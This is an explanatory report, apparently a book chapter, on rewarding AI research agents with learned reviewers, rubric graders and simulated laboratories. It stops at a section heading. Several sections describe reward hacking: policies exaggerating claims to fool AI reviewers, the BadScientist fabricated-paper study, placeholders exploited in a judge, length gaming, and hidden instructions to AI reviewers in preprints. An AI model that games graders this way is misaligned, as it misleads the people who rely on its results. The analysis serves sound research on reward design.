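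In the tests, the judge's answer counted as correct only if it picked the right paper in both possible orders, which random guessing would do 25% of the time. The smallest untrained model scored 5%, so it must have chosen mostly by position. After training, a judge with 30 billion parameters reached 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. The trained judge did equally well on papers from 2025, after its training data ended. It also identified which of two ICLR submissions had the higher review score in 88.5% of pairs. Training improved the judge by 8 to 12 percentage points even on pairs linked to the same researcher and on pairs about similar topics, so it had learned more than which groups and subjects are popular.

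Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge, with 4 billion parameters, to train a policy called Scientific Thinker. The policy reads a highly cited paper and proposes several follow-up ideas. The judge compares every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. With four ideas, for example, one that beats two of the other three earns 0.67. Every comparison has exactly one winner, so the average reward is always 0.5 and can't show the designer whether the policy is improving.

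Three other language models voted on whether the trained or the untrained policy's ideas had more potential, and the trained policy won 81.5% of the time. But a policy trained with rewards from the same small model, without any training on citations, still won 73.0% of the time. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from learning what language models in general rate highly. Nobody carried out any of the ideas. Tong and colleagues also acknowledge that citations undervalue work whose influence comes late, as with the neglected papers that Ke and colleagues studied.

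### Rubrics taken from published papers

A *rubric* is a list of requirements for marking an answer. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), one language model read published papers and extracted from each a research goal and a list of requirements that a good plan should meet. A second model cut each list to ten requirements. One goal was to improve the instructions language models follow when using software tools. Its requirements included some already stated in the goal, such as full automation, and some that weren't, such as learning by trial and error.

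The policy, Qwen3-30B, is given only the goal and writes a plan of up to 750 words. A frozen copy of the same model grades the plan using the rubric. A requirement counts as met only if the relevant part of the plan also follows seven general guidelines, such as being specific and not wasting effort. The reward is the fraction of requirements met. The grader is no more capable than the policy was before training, but it has the rubric, and checking a plan against a rubric is easier than writing the plan.

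Goel and colleagues asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans from the trained policy and the untrained model for 100 goals, with three experts per goal. The experts preferred the trained policy's plan 70% of the time. Its plans scored an average of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the untrained model's. The experts found its plans sounder and more likely to lead to good results, but they rated its plan better in only 36% of comparisons on feasibility and 44% on how clear the plan was to carry out.

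The grader partly caused the loss of feasibility. As training went on, its scores for the plans' economy rose, while those from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, fell. After about 120 steps, the two models' overall scores also began to diverge. The plans were filling up with unnecessary detail, which the weaker grader apparently rewarded. Goel and colleagues avoided the worst of this overoptimisation by using the policy from step 100. A company training the most capable model in existence would have no stronger model for detecting overoptimisation, and Goel and colleagues suggest using human experts instead.

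A rubric can also penalise a good plan for differing from the paper behind it. In the example, a plan that improves the instructions without trial and error loses a mark even if it would work better. The experts considered 84% of the requirements necessary for a good plan, so this problem affects a minority of the marks.

### A general model told to act as a reviewer

A developer can also tell a general model to review papers without training it for the task. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) uses this approach in The AI Scientist, a system that generates an idea in machine learning, runs experiments and writes a paper. A language model then writes five reviews following the guidelines of NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, and uses all five to make a final decision.

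The AI Scientist uses frozen models, so the reviews don't train a policy. Lu and colleagues used the reviews to compare versions of the system, and found that scores rose with newer models and more experiments per paper. They also compared the automated reviewer's decisions on ICLR papers with the conference's own. The human figures in the table come from a different set of papers, which two NeurIPS committees judged separately.

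| | Second human committee | Automated reviewer, papers from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% |
| Share of rejected papers it would accept | 17% | 52% |
| Share of accepted papers it would reject | 52% | 17% |

The two are equally accurate overall but make opposite mistakes. ICLR accepted 32% of submissions in 2025. Out of 100 typical submissions, the automated reviewer would accept about 62, and the conference would have rejected 35 of those. A policy rewarded for each acceptance would therefore earn most of its rewards from papers the conference would have rejected.

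Lu and colleagues also submitted three of the system's papers, which people had picked from a larger number, to an ICLR workshop with the organisers' permission. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI, but not which ones. One paper received an average score of 6.33, enough for acceptance at a workshop that accepted 70% of its submissions. The other two fell short. Lu and colleagues judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

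### How often human reviewers agree

A model that imitates reviewers also learns from their inconsistent judgments. In 2014, the NeurIPS chairs sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees, as they describe in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 25.9% of these papers in 2014 and 23.0% in 2021.

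Those percentages make the committees look more consistent than they were. Both rejected most papers, so they would often have agreed by chance. If each had accepted 22.7% of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or about 35%. If they accepted papers at that same rate but disagreed on 23.0%, then both accepted about 11% of the papers and each accepted roughly another 11% alone. Each committee would therefore have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

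A reviewer model trained on thousands of reviews can average out the quirks of individual reviewers, and might predict a committee's decisions better than a second committee would. But averaging doesn't remove preferences that most reviewers share, and a policy trained on the model's scores will learn to satisfy them.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether reviewers can recognise a good idea before anyone has tried it. In an earlier study, experts had scored research ideas from an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet higher than ideas from people. Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and gave each a randomly chosen idea on a topic they knew. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers without knowing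 whether a person or the AI had produced each idea.

| Score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. Their final scores were also lower on all four, but with only 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones, chance could explain the difference in final scores.

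For a designer who wants to use reviews as a reward, it matters more whether the ideas that scored well before execution also scored well afterwards. The correlation between the overall scores before and after execution was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. With so few ideas, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation, but it offers no evidence that ideas with higher early scores turned out better. The later scores are still opinions, though the reviewers could see the results.

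The reviewers' comments help explain the change. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and judged how exciting that would be. Afterwards they looked at whether it had worked, and also noticed missing comparisons and high running costs. Some AI ideas had gained appeal from ambitious promises. One proposed having native speakers of several languages rate a model's answers, and a reviewer had praised this plan as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, to save time and money. Similar changes affected six AI ideas, but excluding them made no real difference to the results.

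All the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and today's models may propose ideas that hold up better. But the AI's age doesn't affect the weak correlation for human ideas, which suggests that even experts find it hard to predict which ideas will work.

### Why a policy learns to persuade

The result of heating a powder in a furnace depends on the recipe, not on how well the agent describes it. But a reviewer often learns the result only from the agent's text. Suppose each of the four chemical recipes from the first section comes with a written claim about how much it raises the yield, and the reviewer's score rises one point for each percentage point claimed.

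| Proposal | True gain | Claimed gain | Advantage from the experiment | Advantage from the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | +1 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 6 | −1 | +3 |
| C | −1 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| D | 3 | 3 | +2 | 0 |

The experiment pushes the policy towards D, the best recipe. The review pushes it towards B, which doesn't improve the yield, and away from A, which works and is described honestly. A real reviewer would be more sceptical, but any remaining tendency to believe large claims would push the policy in the same direction. Experiments can also reward the wrong thing, as the A-Lab's misread powders showed, but better writing won't change the instrument's measurements.

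Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *BadScientist*, measured how far AI reviewers believe such claims. They had GPT-5 write machine-learning papers with invented data, using five tactics separately and together, and had three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) review them. *BadScientist* used 200 real ICLR submissions to set two acceptance thresholds. The stricter one was meant to match the conference's 32% acceptance rate, and the looser one was the score at which real papers had at least an even chance of acceptance.

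| Tactic | Accepted, stricter threshold | Accepted, looser threshold | At least one reviewer questioned the paper's integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming extraordinary gains | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Choosing favourable comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Adding elaborate statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polishing the presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Hiding a gap in a proof | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
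| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

Extraordinary claims worked best, getting invented papers accepted about twice as often as real ones. Some reviewers flagged a problem and recommended acceptance anyway. When o3 flagged integrity concerns in a paper claiming extraordinary gains, it still gave an accepting score a third of the time.

Telling the reviewers to look for fabrication didn't solve this. In a test on 50 real and 50 invented papers, the instruction raised the share that drew a warning from 57% to 86%, but the share accepted also rose, from 28% to 44%. The most accurate detector, o3, classified 67% of the papers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The other two models did little better than guessing, or worse.

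These reviewers are now old, and newer models may be harder to fool. But GPT-5 wrote its papers without knowing anything about the reviewers or seeing their scores, whereas a policy in training gets a score for every attempt and can learn which tactics work.

In *Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026), a policy received a research question taken from a published paper and proposed a method. A language model judge compared the proposal with the paper's abstract, which the policy couldn't see, and gave a reward of 1 if the main idea matched. The policy learned to write very long proposals, or vague ones that could match almost anything. It also learned to leave a placeholder where the idea should have been, which the judge filled in from the abstract and then rewarded as a match.

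Salimi and colleagues tried more than fifty ways of instructing the judge. In the version they chose, two copies of a model debate the proposal and a third decides. On 177 expert-labelled examples, the share of approvals that were correct rose from 85% with a single judge to 100% with the debate. But the debate version rejected 70% of the proposals it should have approved. It therefore approved at most 53 of the 177, so an error rate of a few per cent among its approvals could have gone unnoticed. A policy that happened to produce a proposal the judge wrongly approved would be rewarded for producing more like it.

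The training still seems to have helped. On 30 open questions from doctoral students, human experts gave the trained policy 3.43 out of 5 for novelty and 3.38 for expected effectiveness, compared with 2.83 and 2.93 for the untrained model. The trained policy scored slightly lower on feasibility. Part of the gain may come from letting the trained policy choose the best of ten attempts.

A policy can also please a reviewer in cruder ways. Goel and colleagues' policy wrote longer and longer plans, because a longer plan has more chances to meet a requirement and language models tend to favour length. This continued until they imposed the 750-word limit. Jiang and colleagues cite reports of preprints that contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers. A policy could find that trick by chance, and the reward would then reinforce it.

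A reviewer model may also favour familiar work. Salimi and colleagues' reward depends on resemblance to a paper that a conference has already accepted, and they acknowledge that it could favour proposals similar to well-known research. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier findings that AI reviews give too much weight to technical validity and too little to novelty, compared with expert reviews. Under such a reward, a sound but minor variation on existing work is a safer choice for the policy than an idea that would open a new field.

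### What reviewers can add

Reviewers may still be worth using because they cover questions an experiment can't answer. A reward based on information gain gives equal credit for one bit about a contaminated bottle and one bit about whether a drug works, while any competent reviewer knows that the drug matters more. Tong and colleagues argue that developers have mostly trained AI to carry out research and neglected the choice of what to study. A reviewer can also point out a missing control before anyone runs the experiment, and so can reward good research practice even when the result is disappointing.

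Goel and colleagues add that a computer can't run the experiments for most science. In medicine, nobody can build an accurate enough simulator, and testing a half-trained policy's plans on patients would be unethical. They compare their method to an apprenticeship, in which a supervisor criticises a student's plans before the student acts on them.

Reviewers can also save money by filtering ideas before expensive tests. Si and colleagues' reviewers took 52 minutes on average to review a finished paper. If reviewing an idea takes as long, reviewing ten takes about 9 hours, while carrying them all out would take over 1,000. The benefit depends on how well the reviews predict the results. The top-scoring idea out of ten typically has a review score about 1.5 standard deviations above average. If the correlation between reviews and results is 0.5, that idea's results should be about 0.77 standard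 deviations better than average. With a correlation of 0.16, the figure is 0.25, and with no correlation it is zero.

Overrating an idea does less harm when the model filters ideas for testing than when it supplies the reward, because a persuasive but worthless idea will still fail in the experiment. Wrongly rejecting a good idea is harder to correct, because nobody finds out what the experiment would have shown. If the filter undervalues unfamiliar ideas, the laboratory will keep missing them. The designer can check for this by testing a small random sample of rejected ideas.

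### Combining review with experiments

The AI Scientist runs its experiments before it writes the paper, so its reviewer, unlike CycleReviewer, reads about experiments that took place. One model checks the code, another checks the figures, and the system marks failed runs so that they can be repaired. The paper can still be wrong, and Lu and colleagues list incorrect implementations of the main idea and inaccurate citations among the system's common faults.

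The way the designer combines the two scores can change which paper wins. Suppose a paper with invented results gets 8 from the reviewer and 0 from an independent attempt to reproduce them, while an honest paper gets 5 and 2. If the designer adds the scores, the invented paper wins by 8 to 7. If the designer counts the review only when the result can be reproduced, the honest paper wins by 5 to 0, because persuasive writing can't make up for a failed check. Jiang and colleagues similarly recommend that conferences not accept a paper with an integrity warning unless a senior reviewer overrides the warning.

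The designer could also have the reviewer score the plan before any results exist, as journals do with Registered Reports, and use the experiment to score the outcome. The policy then can't exaggerate its results to the reviewer. The policy could still propose more than it will do, as in the idea with the native speakers, so the reward for the plan should depend on the agent carrying it out as written.

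Si and colleagues suggest training models to predict the outcomes of ideas that people have already carried out, and using those predictions as rewards. The judge would then be trained on results instead of opinions. It would need fresh results as the policy changes, since the predictor in LM2LM became worse than chance without them.

None of this gives the designer a quick way to check a judgement of importance. In Goel and colleagues' method, a human researcher chooses the goal and decides whether it is new and worth pursuing. The reward depends only on how well the policy plans to reach that goal.

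## Training on simulated laboratories with hidden answers

A designer can also invent a question, hide the answer and let the agent look for it. A program generates a circuit with a fault, a network of chemical reactions or an invented force law. The agent runs simulated experiments within a budget and submits a conclusion, which a verifier compares with the answer the program stored at the start. The aim is to train the skill of inquiry, such as choosing experiments that separate rival explanations, because the facts the agent finds have no use outside the simulation.

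An environment like this is a *closed simulation*, meaning that all its responses come from rules or data built in beforehand. It avoids two weaknesses of replayed data. The policy can't have memorised the answer, because the program makes a new world for each task, and the simulator can compute the result of any permitted experiment, including ones nobody has run. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025), a survey, adds that some real experiments are unsafe, whereas simulators have let robots practise millions of times before real-world use.

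### One episode, from hidden truth to reward

*Openhagen Worlds*, which Alexander Boesgaard Lorup published in November 2026, contains 27 families of simulated tasks at several levels of difficulty. In one family, the agent has to find the direct causes of some quantity. Lorup released a recorded episode played by the *oracle*, a scripted program that reasons almost ideally.

The world in this episode has four measured quantities: humidity, pressure, turbidity and growth. The generator made humidity raise pressure, and pressure raise both growth and turbidity. A fifth factor, which the agent can't observe, affects both humidity and growth. The agent sees a statistical summary of 200 earlier samples and has to name the direct causes of growth. It may intervene up to four times, each time fixing one quantity at a chosen value and receiving the averages of 20 new samples. It also knows from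 the instructions that all effects are linear and that a direct cause changes growth by at least 0.6 per unit.

The oracle needed three interventions.

| Intervention | Humidity | Pressure | Turbidity | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (earlier samples) | 8.38 | 12.39 | 21.94 | 21.88 |
| Humidity set to 13.3 | 13.3 | 17.90 | 26.89 | 28.57 |
| Pressure set to 18.2 | 8.61 | 18.2 | 27.01 | 29.41 |
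| Turbidity set to 27.8 | 8.23 | 12.05 | 27.8 | 21.29 |

Raising turbidity hardly changed growth, so turbidity isn't a cause. Raising pressure by 5.81 raised growth by 7.53, or about 1.3 per unit. Raising humidity raised pressure by 5.51, which alone should add about 7.1 to growth. Growth actually rose by 6.7. A direct effect of humidity would have shifted growth by at least another 3 points, so humidity affects growth only through pressure.

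The oracle answered "pressure" and the verifier gave it a reward of 1. Any other answer would have earned 0, as would exceeding the intervention budget or intervening outside the permitted range. An agent that relied on the 200 earlier samples would probably have named humidity as well, because the unobserved factor makes humidity and growth vary together.

### The admission test

If an agent can earn the reward without reasoning, training will teach it to skip it. Lorup therefore runs scripted programs on 64 instances of each level and includes the level only if the programs' success rates fall within set limits.

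| Program | What it does | Success required |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Keeps track of every explanation that fits the readings and picks experiments that best divide them | At least 75% |
| Naive policy | Follows the strongest plausible strategy that involves no deduction, such as probing in a fixed order | At most 25% |
| Shortcuts | Follow specific habits, such as measuring only at the two safety limits or submitting the answer to another instance | At most 35% each |

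The oracle's result shows that the budget is large enough to solve the task. On the 92 basic levels, the naive policy never exceeded 19% and no shortcut exceeded 33%, which shows that deduction makes a difference. The test covers only the shortcuts somebody thought to write, so a policy in training may still find others.

Another program carries out every allowed experiment in a fixed order and leaves the analysis to the oracle. It doesn't affect the admission decision, but it shows which skill a family trains. It succeeded on 98 to 100% of instances in a family about telling four reaction mechanisms apart, so the analysis is the hard part of that family. In a family about discovering a hidden rule for sets of three numbers, it succeeded on only 2 to 28%, so the agent has to choose its experiments well.

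### Learning from successful episodes

Lorup first trained a model with 9 billion parameters by *expert iteration*. The model plays many episodes, the designer keeps the successful ones, and the model learns to imitate them before playing again. After three rounds on twelve families, Lorup ran four more on a wider selection, adding some successful episodes from larger models. Lorup kept three of the fifteen main families out of the training.

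| Families | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve used in training | 9.0% | 14.8% |
| Three held out, together | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| Held out: telling reaction mechanisms apart | 15.3% | 25.0% |
| Held out: finding a counterfeit coin | 9.7% | 25.0% |
| Held out: working out a machine's hidden states | 0% | 0% |

The model improved at least as much on the held-out families as on the trained ones, which is encouraging. But each held-out family closely resembles a trained one. For example, finding a counterfeit coin with a balance is similar to finding a contaminated sample by testing mixtures. There were also only three held-out families, and the model did not improve at all on one of them, so it is hard to tell how well the skill would transfer to less similar problems.

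Some of the improvement came from the model learning to give answers in the right form. Before training, it ended 59% of its contaminated-sample episodes with replies that contained no legal action. Its success rate in that family rose from 33% to 80%, while the average rise across the other eleven trained families was only 3.4 percentage points. The five main families in which the model had never succeeded hardly improved, because it had no successes of its own to imitate.

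Training also made the model more likely to take a shortcut. Some tasks in the causal family ask for the combined effect of two causes, which calls for an intervention. The model answered 5 of 23 such tasks from the earlier samples alone before training, and 19 of 24 afterwards. An estimate from those samples is close enough to earn the reward in 7 to 16% of cases, which is far below the admission test's 35% limit but about as often as the model succeeded on these tasks overall. An admission test strict enough for measuring a strong model can therefore be too loose for training a weak one. Lorup recommends keeping only episodes in which the agent ran the relevant experiment.

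### Reinforcement learning on replication tasks

Lorup then used reinforcement learning on two more families, starting from the same 9-billion-parameter model after a short warm-up. In a *replication* task, the agent receives a scientist's claim about a treatment, the original data, a log of quality problems and a budget. It analyses the data, gives a first verdict, and designs and runs a simulated replication. It then decides whether to retain, revise or reject the claim, or to call the evidence insufficient.

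A common trap is to treat measurements as independent when they aren't. If a scientist treats whole cages of mice, for example, five mice in one cage count as one independent observation because they share the same conditions. The verifier recalculates every analysis the agent cites. It gives a reward of 1 only if the agent counted the right units, excluded exactly the measurements that the log gives grounds to exclude, stayed within the budget and applied the laboratory's decision rule correctly. An agent that follows the rule gets full reward even when random noise in the data leads to the wrong conclusion, so the reward depends more on conduct than on luck.

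Each update used 24 new tasks with eight attempts at each. The 16 updates took 3,072 attempts and 9.4 hours on one chip, or about 11 seconds per attempt. At the A-Lab's rate of 21 recipes a day, 3,072 real experiments would take almost five months.

A second run replaced a third of the replication tasks with *method comparison* tasks, in which the agent decides whether two ways of measuring patient samples are interchangeable. The table shows success on new tasks from both families.

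| Model | Replication | Method comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.1% | 14.1% |
| Trained on replication only | 72.1% | 12.5% |
| Trained on both | 58.3% | 32.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with the same limits on its reasoning | 44.6% | 35.9% |

The large rise from 22.1% to 72.1% came on worlds the model had never seen. But practice on replication did not improve its performance on method comparison, although both tasks involve designing an experiment and analysing laboratory data. The trained model's lead over DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also depends on the strict limits, which often cut off the larger model's reasoning. Each result comes from a single training run, so another run might give somewhat different results.

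### Where strong models still fail

Stronger models already solve most of the shorter tasks. Lorup tested GPT-6.1 Sol on harder levels, including campaigns in which the agent answers a series of questions about one hidden system. The agent can't take back an answer, later questions depend on earlier ones, and the campaign counts as solved only if every answer is right.

| Task | Solved by GPT-6.1 Sol | Solved by the oracle |
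|---|---|---|
| Single questions | 37 of 42 | 38 of 42 |
| Campaigns with three stages | 12 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Campaigns with five stages | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Campaigns with eight or more stages | 8 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| Counterfeit coins in 20 batches | 1 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Small chances of error add up over a long campaign. An agent with an independent 93% chance of getting each stage right would complete only about 56% of eight-stage campaigns, which is close to the 8 of 14 (57%) that the model completed.

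The main cause of failure was poor note-taking. In the longest campaigns, the model sees only its recent results and has a small notebook for everything else. Later questions concern early facts that it can no longer measure. Lorup examined 32 failed campaigns and found that the model had used its whole experimental budget in all of them but had left room in its notebook in 29. It repeated experiments whose results it had lost, or it recorded early numbers too roughly. Making single questions more complicated, for instance by including a known number of false test results, hurt performance far less, and the model still solved 7 or 8 out of 8.

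The designer chose to make the notebook small. An agent in a real laboratory could search a complete log of its measurements, which would probably remove much of this difficulty without further training.

### Altered physics and real datasets

Another simulated laboratory, *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025), alters known laws in 12 areas of physics, so that an agent that recites the textbook version gets the wrong answer. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) notes that the altered laws still have consistent physical units. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) describes 27 variants in each area, combining three levels of equation difficulty, three versions of the law and three degrees of complexity in the surrounding system, for a total of 324 tasks. According to *Openhagen Worlds*, reasoning models found the right equation in 70 to 100%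 of the easiest tasks, but only two of them exceeded 6% on the hardest. Those figures predate the newest models.

SciDisco, the system in *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL*, uses real datasets instead of invented worlds. The agent can't run new experiments, but it has to test a hypothesis on the existing data. A program first runs a reference analysis and stores the necessary steps in a hidden graph, including which must come before others. If there are five steps, the agent earns a sixth of the reward for completing each one and the last sixth for a valid final submission.

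Training a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate worked examples raised its success rate on a benchmark of data-science tasks from 32.4% to 46.8%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 49.5% with one reward per episode, or to 56.3% with a reward for each step. But rewarding each step also ties the policy to the designer's idea of a proper analysis, so an agent that correctly combines two steps into one gets no credit for either.

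*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) contains 22 simulated worlds with strange physics, including hidden particles, extra dimensions and forces that change over time. The agent places test particles, watches them move and submits both a program that predicts their motion and an explanation in words. A language model grades the explanation against a human-written rubric. To pass, the agent needs accurate predictions and an explanation score of at least 0.9 out of 1.

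Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of the worlds with a single attempt and 50% with five. GPT-5.5 made more accurate predictions but passed only 22% and 36%, so a reward for prediction alone would have favoured GPT-5.5 despite its poorer explanations. Wiemann and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 settled on a law early and then adjusted the numbers instead of reconsidering the law itself.

### Questions that no allowed experiment can settle

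Storing the truth in advance doesn't guarantee that the agent can discover it. Suppose a battery charges a capacitor through a resistor, and the agent can measure only the charge on the capacitor over time. If the designer doubles the voltage and the resistance and halves the capacitance, the charge follows exactly the same curve. An agent that has to report the resistance can only guess, however many times it repeats the experiment. It could find the answer if it could also measure the voltage across the capacitor.

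*When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) gives the general rule that if two worlds produce the same distribution of readings in every permitted experiment, neither more of those experiments nor a larger model can tell them apart.

*LLM-IDEA* (Shetty and Braga-Neto, 2026) reports this problem in two of the eleven public worlds of *DiscoverPhysics*. The designers defined the force in these worlds with a mathematical operator called a fractional Laplacian. For particles in the simulator, this amounts to an ordinary power law, in which the force is proportional to 1/r^(3−2α), where r is the distance and α is a constant. If α is 0.5, the force is proportional to 1/r². But the rubric gave its highest marks only for naming the fractional operator, which no allowed experiment can distinguish from the power law.

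Shetty and Braga-Neto then looked at published results for 13 models, averaging each model's attempts at a world. In the two faulty worlds, models predicted the motion accurately in 15 cases, and their explanations failed in all 15. In worlds where the default experiment could settle the questions, explanations failed in 5 of the 9 cases with accurate predictions. If the fault made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 80 times. The fault doesn't explain every low score, since models also did badly in a world with hidden matter whose properties the experiments could have revealed.

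A faulty rubric would do more harm in training than in a test. If it rewarded a policy for happening to mention a fractional operator but not for correctly reporting a power law, the policy might, after enough updates, mention fractional operators whenever it saw a power law. *Openhagen Worlds* guards against this by rejecting instances whose answers the allowed experiments can't determine.

### What the simulated worlds leave out

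In all these environments, the designer chooses the question. Each Openhagen task also states the complete scoring rule, so the agent never has to decide whether the causes of growth are worth investigating or how strong the evidence should be.

The simulated apparatus is also more predictable than real apparatus. *SciGame* (2026), another set of simulated worlds with altered laws, has no measurement noise. *DiscoverPhysics* adds random noise, but no errors that shift all the readings in the same direction. Some Openhagen tasks include drifting instruments and false test results, but only because Lorup programmed them. The A-Lab's software error with mixed metals was harder to deal with because nobody there had expected it.

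A simulated world also limits the possible explanations, whereas a chemist whose reaction keeps failing has no complete list of causes to search. In the episode about growth, the instructions listed three candidate causes and specified that all effects were linear. With this information and a programming tool, GPT-6.1 Sol could systematically search the possible structures, much as the oracle does.

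*DiscoverPhysics* comes closer to this situation because it doesn't tell the agent which variables matter or whether there are hidden particles. The strongest models failed mainly in worlds with hidden structure of this kind. Even there, the designer had to think of the explanation before programming the world and writing the rubric.

### Evidence that the skill carries over

No published study appears to have trained an agent in simulated worlds of this kind and then tested whether it does better in live experiments. Wiemann and colleagues expect that reinforcement learning would improve scores on their worlds, but caution that the improvement might not extend to scientific discovery in general.

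The closest evidence comes from existing data. Lorup took the model trained on replication and tested it on a broader set of laboratory analysis problems. Its score was 50.1% before training and 60.5% after, because it finished more often. The share of problems it answered in the required form rose from 81% to 98%, but its accuracy stayed at about 64% on the problems it answered both before and after training. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with more room to reason, scored 84.9%.

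Another test used 38 tasks based on published data from real cancer experiments. The trained model scored 45.4%, compared with 44.7% before reinforcement learning, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 89.5%. A version saved after 12 of the 16 updates scored 58.6%. The skill may have carried over for a while and then faded, but this is uncertain because all 38 tasks came from only three experiments.

SciDisco gives somewhat stronger evidence, since its model improved on benchmarks that other researchers had built. Kriz and colleagues trained a model to ask informative questions, and it also did better in simulated consultations that used cases from a real clinical dataset. Neither study required the agent to run a physical experiment.

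A direct test would give a model the same live campaigns and the same budget before and after its simulated training. The campaigns would have to pose questions that the simulator's designer had not anticipated, and there would have to be enough of them to distinguish improvement from luck. Lorup has set aside another test based on real replication studies and has not yet reported the results, but that test also uses data scientists have already collected.

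## Can a research agent be trained entirely in closed simulations?

Some researchers argue that practice in simulated laboratories could never be enough to train a research agent, however good the simulations become. They rarely state the argument step by step, but it has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A closed simulation returns only what follows from the rules and data its designer put there.
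2. Some of the facts that research needs do not follow from anything anyone has written down.
3. A reward computed inside the simulation therefore cannot favour finding those facts.
4. So training in closed simulations alone cannot produce an agent fit for real research.

Suppose a simulator wrongly implies that a certain compound superconducts at 200 kelvin (−73°C). An agent trained in it earns full reward for reporting this and nothing for reporting the truth, so more training only reinforces the mistake.

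### The case for real experiments

Fedus and Çubuk founded Periodic Labs on this view. The company's launch statement, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab*, calls intelligence "necessary, but not sufficient", because new knowledge arises only when ideas turn out to be consistent with reality. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*, Fedus describes how one of Periodic's engineers looked up a physical property in the literature and found reported values that spanned many orders of magnitude. A model trained on those reports can at best reproduce that range, and somebody has to measure the property again to narrow the range.

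Çubuk says that a person shut in a room with no chance to try things out wouldn't discover anything important, and neither would a language model. Çubuk therefore argues that models also have to learn the method of scientific inquiry, using real physics, "not just the simulation". When a simulator turns out to be wrong, the company uses experimental results to correct it.

In the October 2026 interview that 机器之心 reports, Fedus applies the argument to a hypothetical superintelligence that surveys everything people know, throws out the claims that contradict each other, runs some simulations and arrives at several hypotheses about the world. Fedus says that without a way to test them, it could only go on thinking, and therefore regards laboratory testing as non-negotiable.

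In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) worry more about rewards based on human opinion than about simulation. If experts set the reward by judging a proposal before anyone has tried it, the agent can't discover a strategy that the experts underrate. Silver and Sutton want *grounded* rewards, which come from the consequences of the agent's actions. They write that an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by testing it against the world. Without such tests, they argue, an agent becomes an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

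Silver and Sutton also argue that agents trained in simulators mastered backgammon, Go and StarCraft, but did not progress from closed problems with one exact reward to the open-ended problems of real life. Yet they accept a materials simulator as a source of grounded reward for an agent looking for stronger materials. Their objection therefore applies fully to models of peer review, but much less to simulated laboratories.

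### What the data processing inequality rules out

The first premise has a mathematical counterpart, the *data processing inequality*. Let W be an unknown fact about the world, X everything on record that bears on it, and Y whatever a simulator built from X produces. The *mutual information* I(X;W) is the expected information gain about W, in bits, from learning X. The inequality is

I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W).

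Processing can preserve or lose information about W, but it can't add any. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that this holds for random transformations as well as deterministic ones, so mixing random numbers into a simulator doesn't add information about W.

Suppose a compound has a 50% prior chance of superconducting at 200 kelvin, and the only evidence is an old measurement of a type that is right 80% of the time.

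| Evidence | Information about the compound (bits) |
|---|---|
| The old measurement | 0.28 |
| A million simulated experiments based on the old measurement | at most 0.28 |
| The same, if the designer had a 10% chance of copying the measurement down wrongly | at most 0.17 |
| The old measurement and one new, independent measurement | 0.46 |

A new measurement is more useful than even a large number of simulated ones. This supports Fedus's point about the property whose reported values vary widely, because if the reports don't contain enough evidence to show which of them is right, no amount of computing will reveal it.

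The inequality has limits, though. X includes everything the designer knows, so if the simulator contains the laws of quantum mechanics, those laws may already determine whether the compound superconducts. The inequality also doesn't limit mathematical discovery. If the Riemann hypothesis follows from the axioms, it has no uncertainty in the sense used here, and a proof would contain no new information.

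### What computation can add

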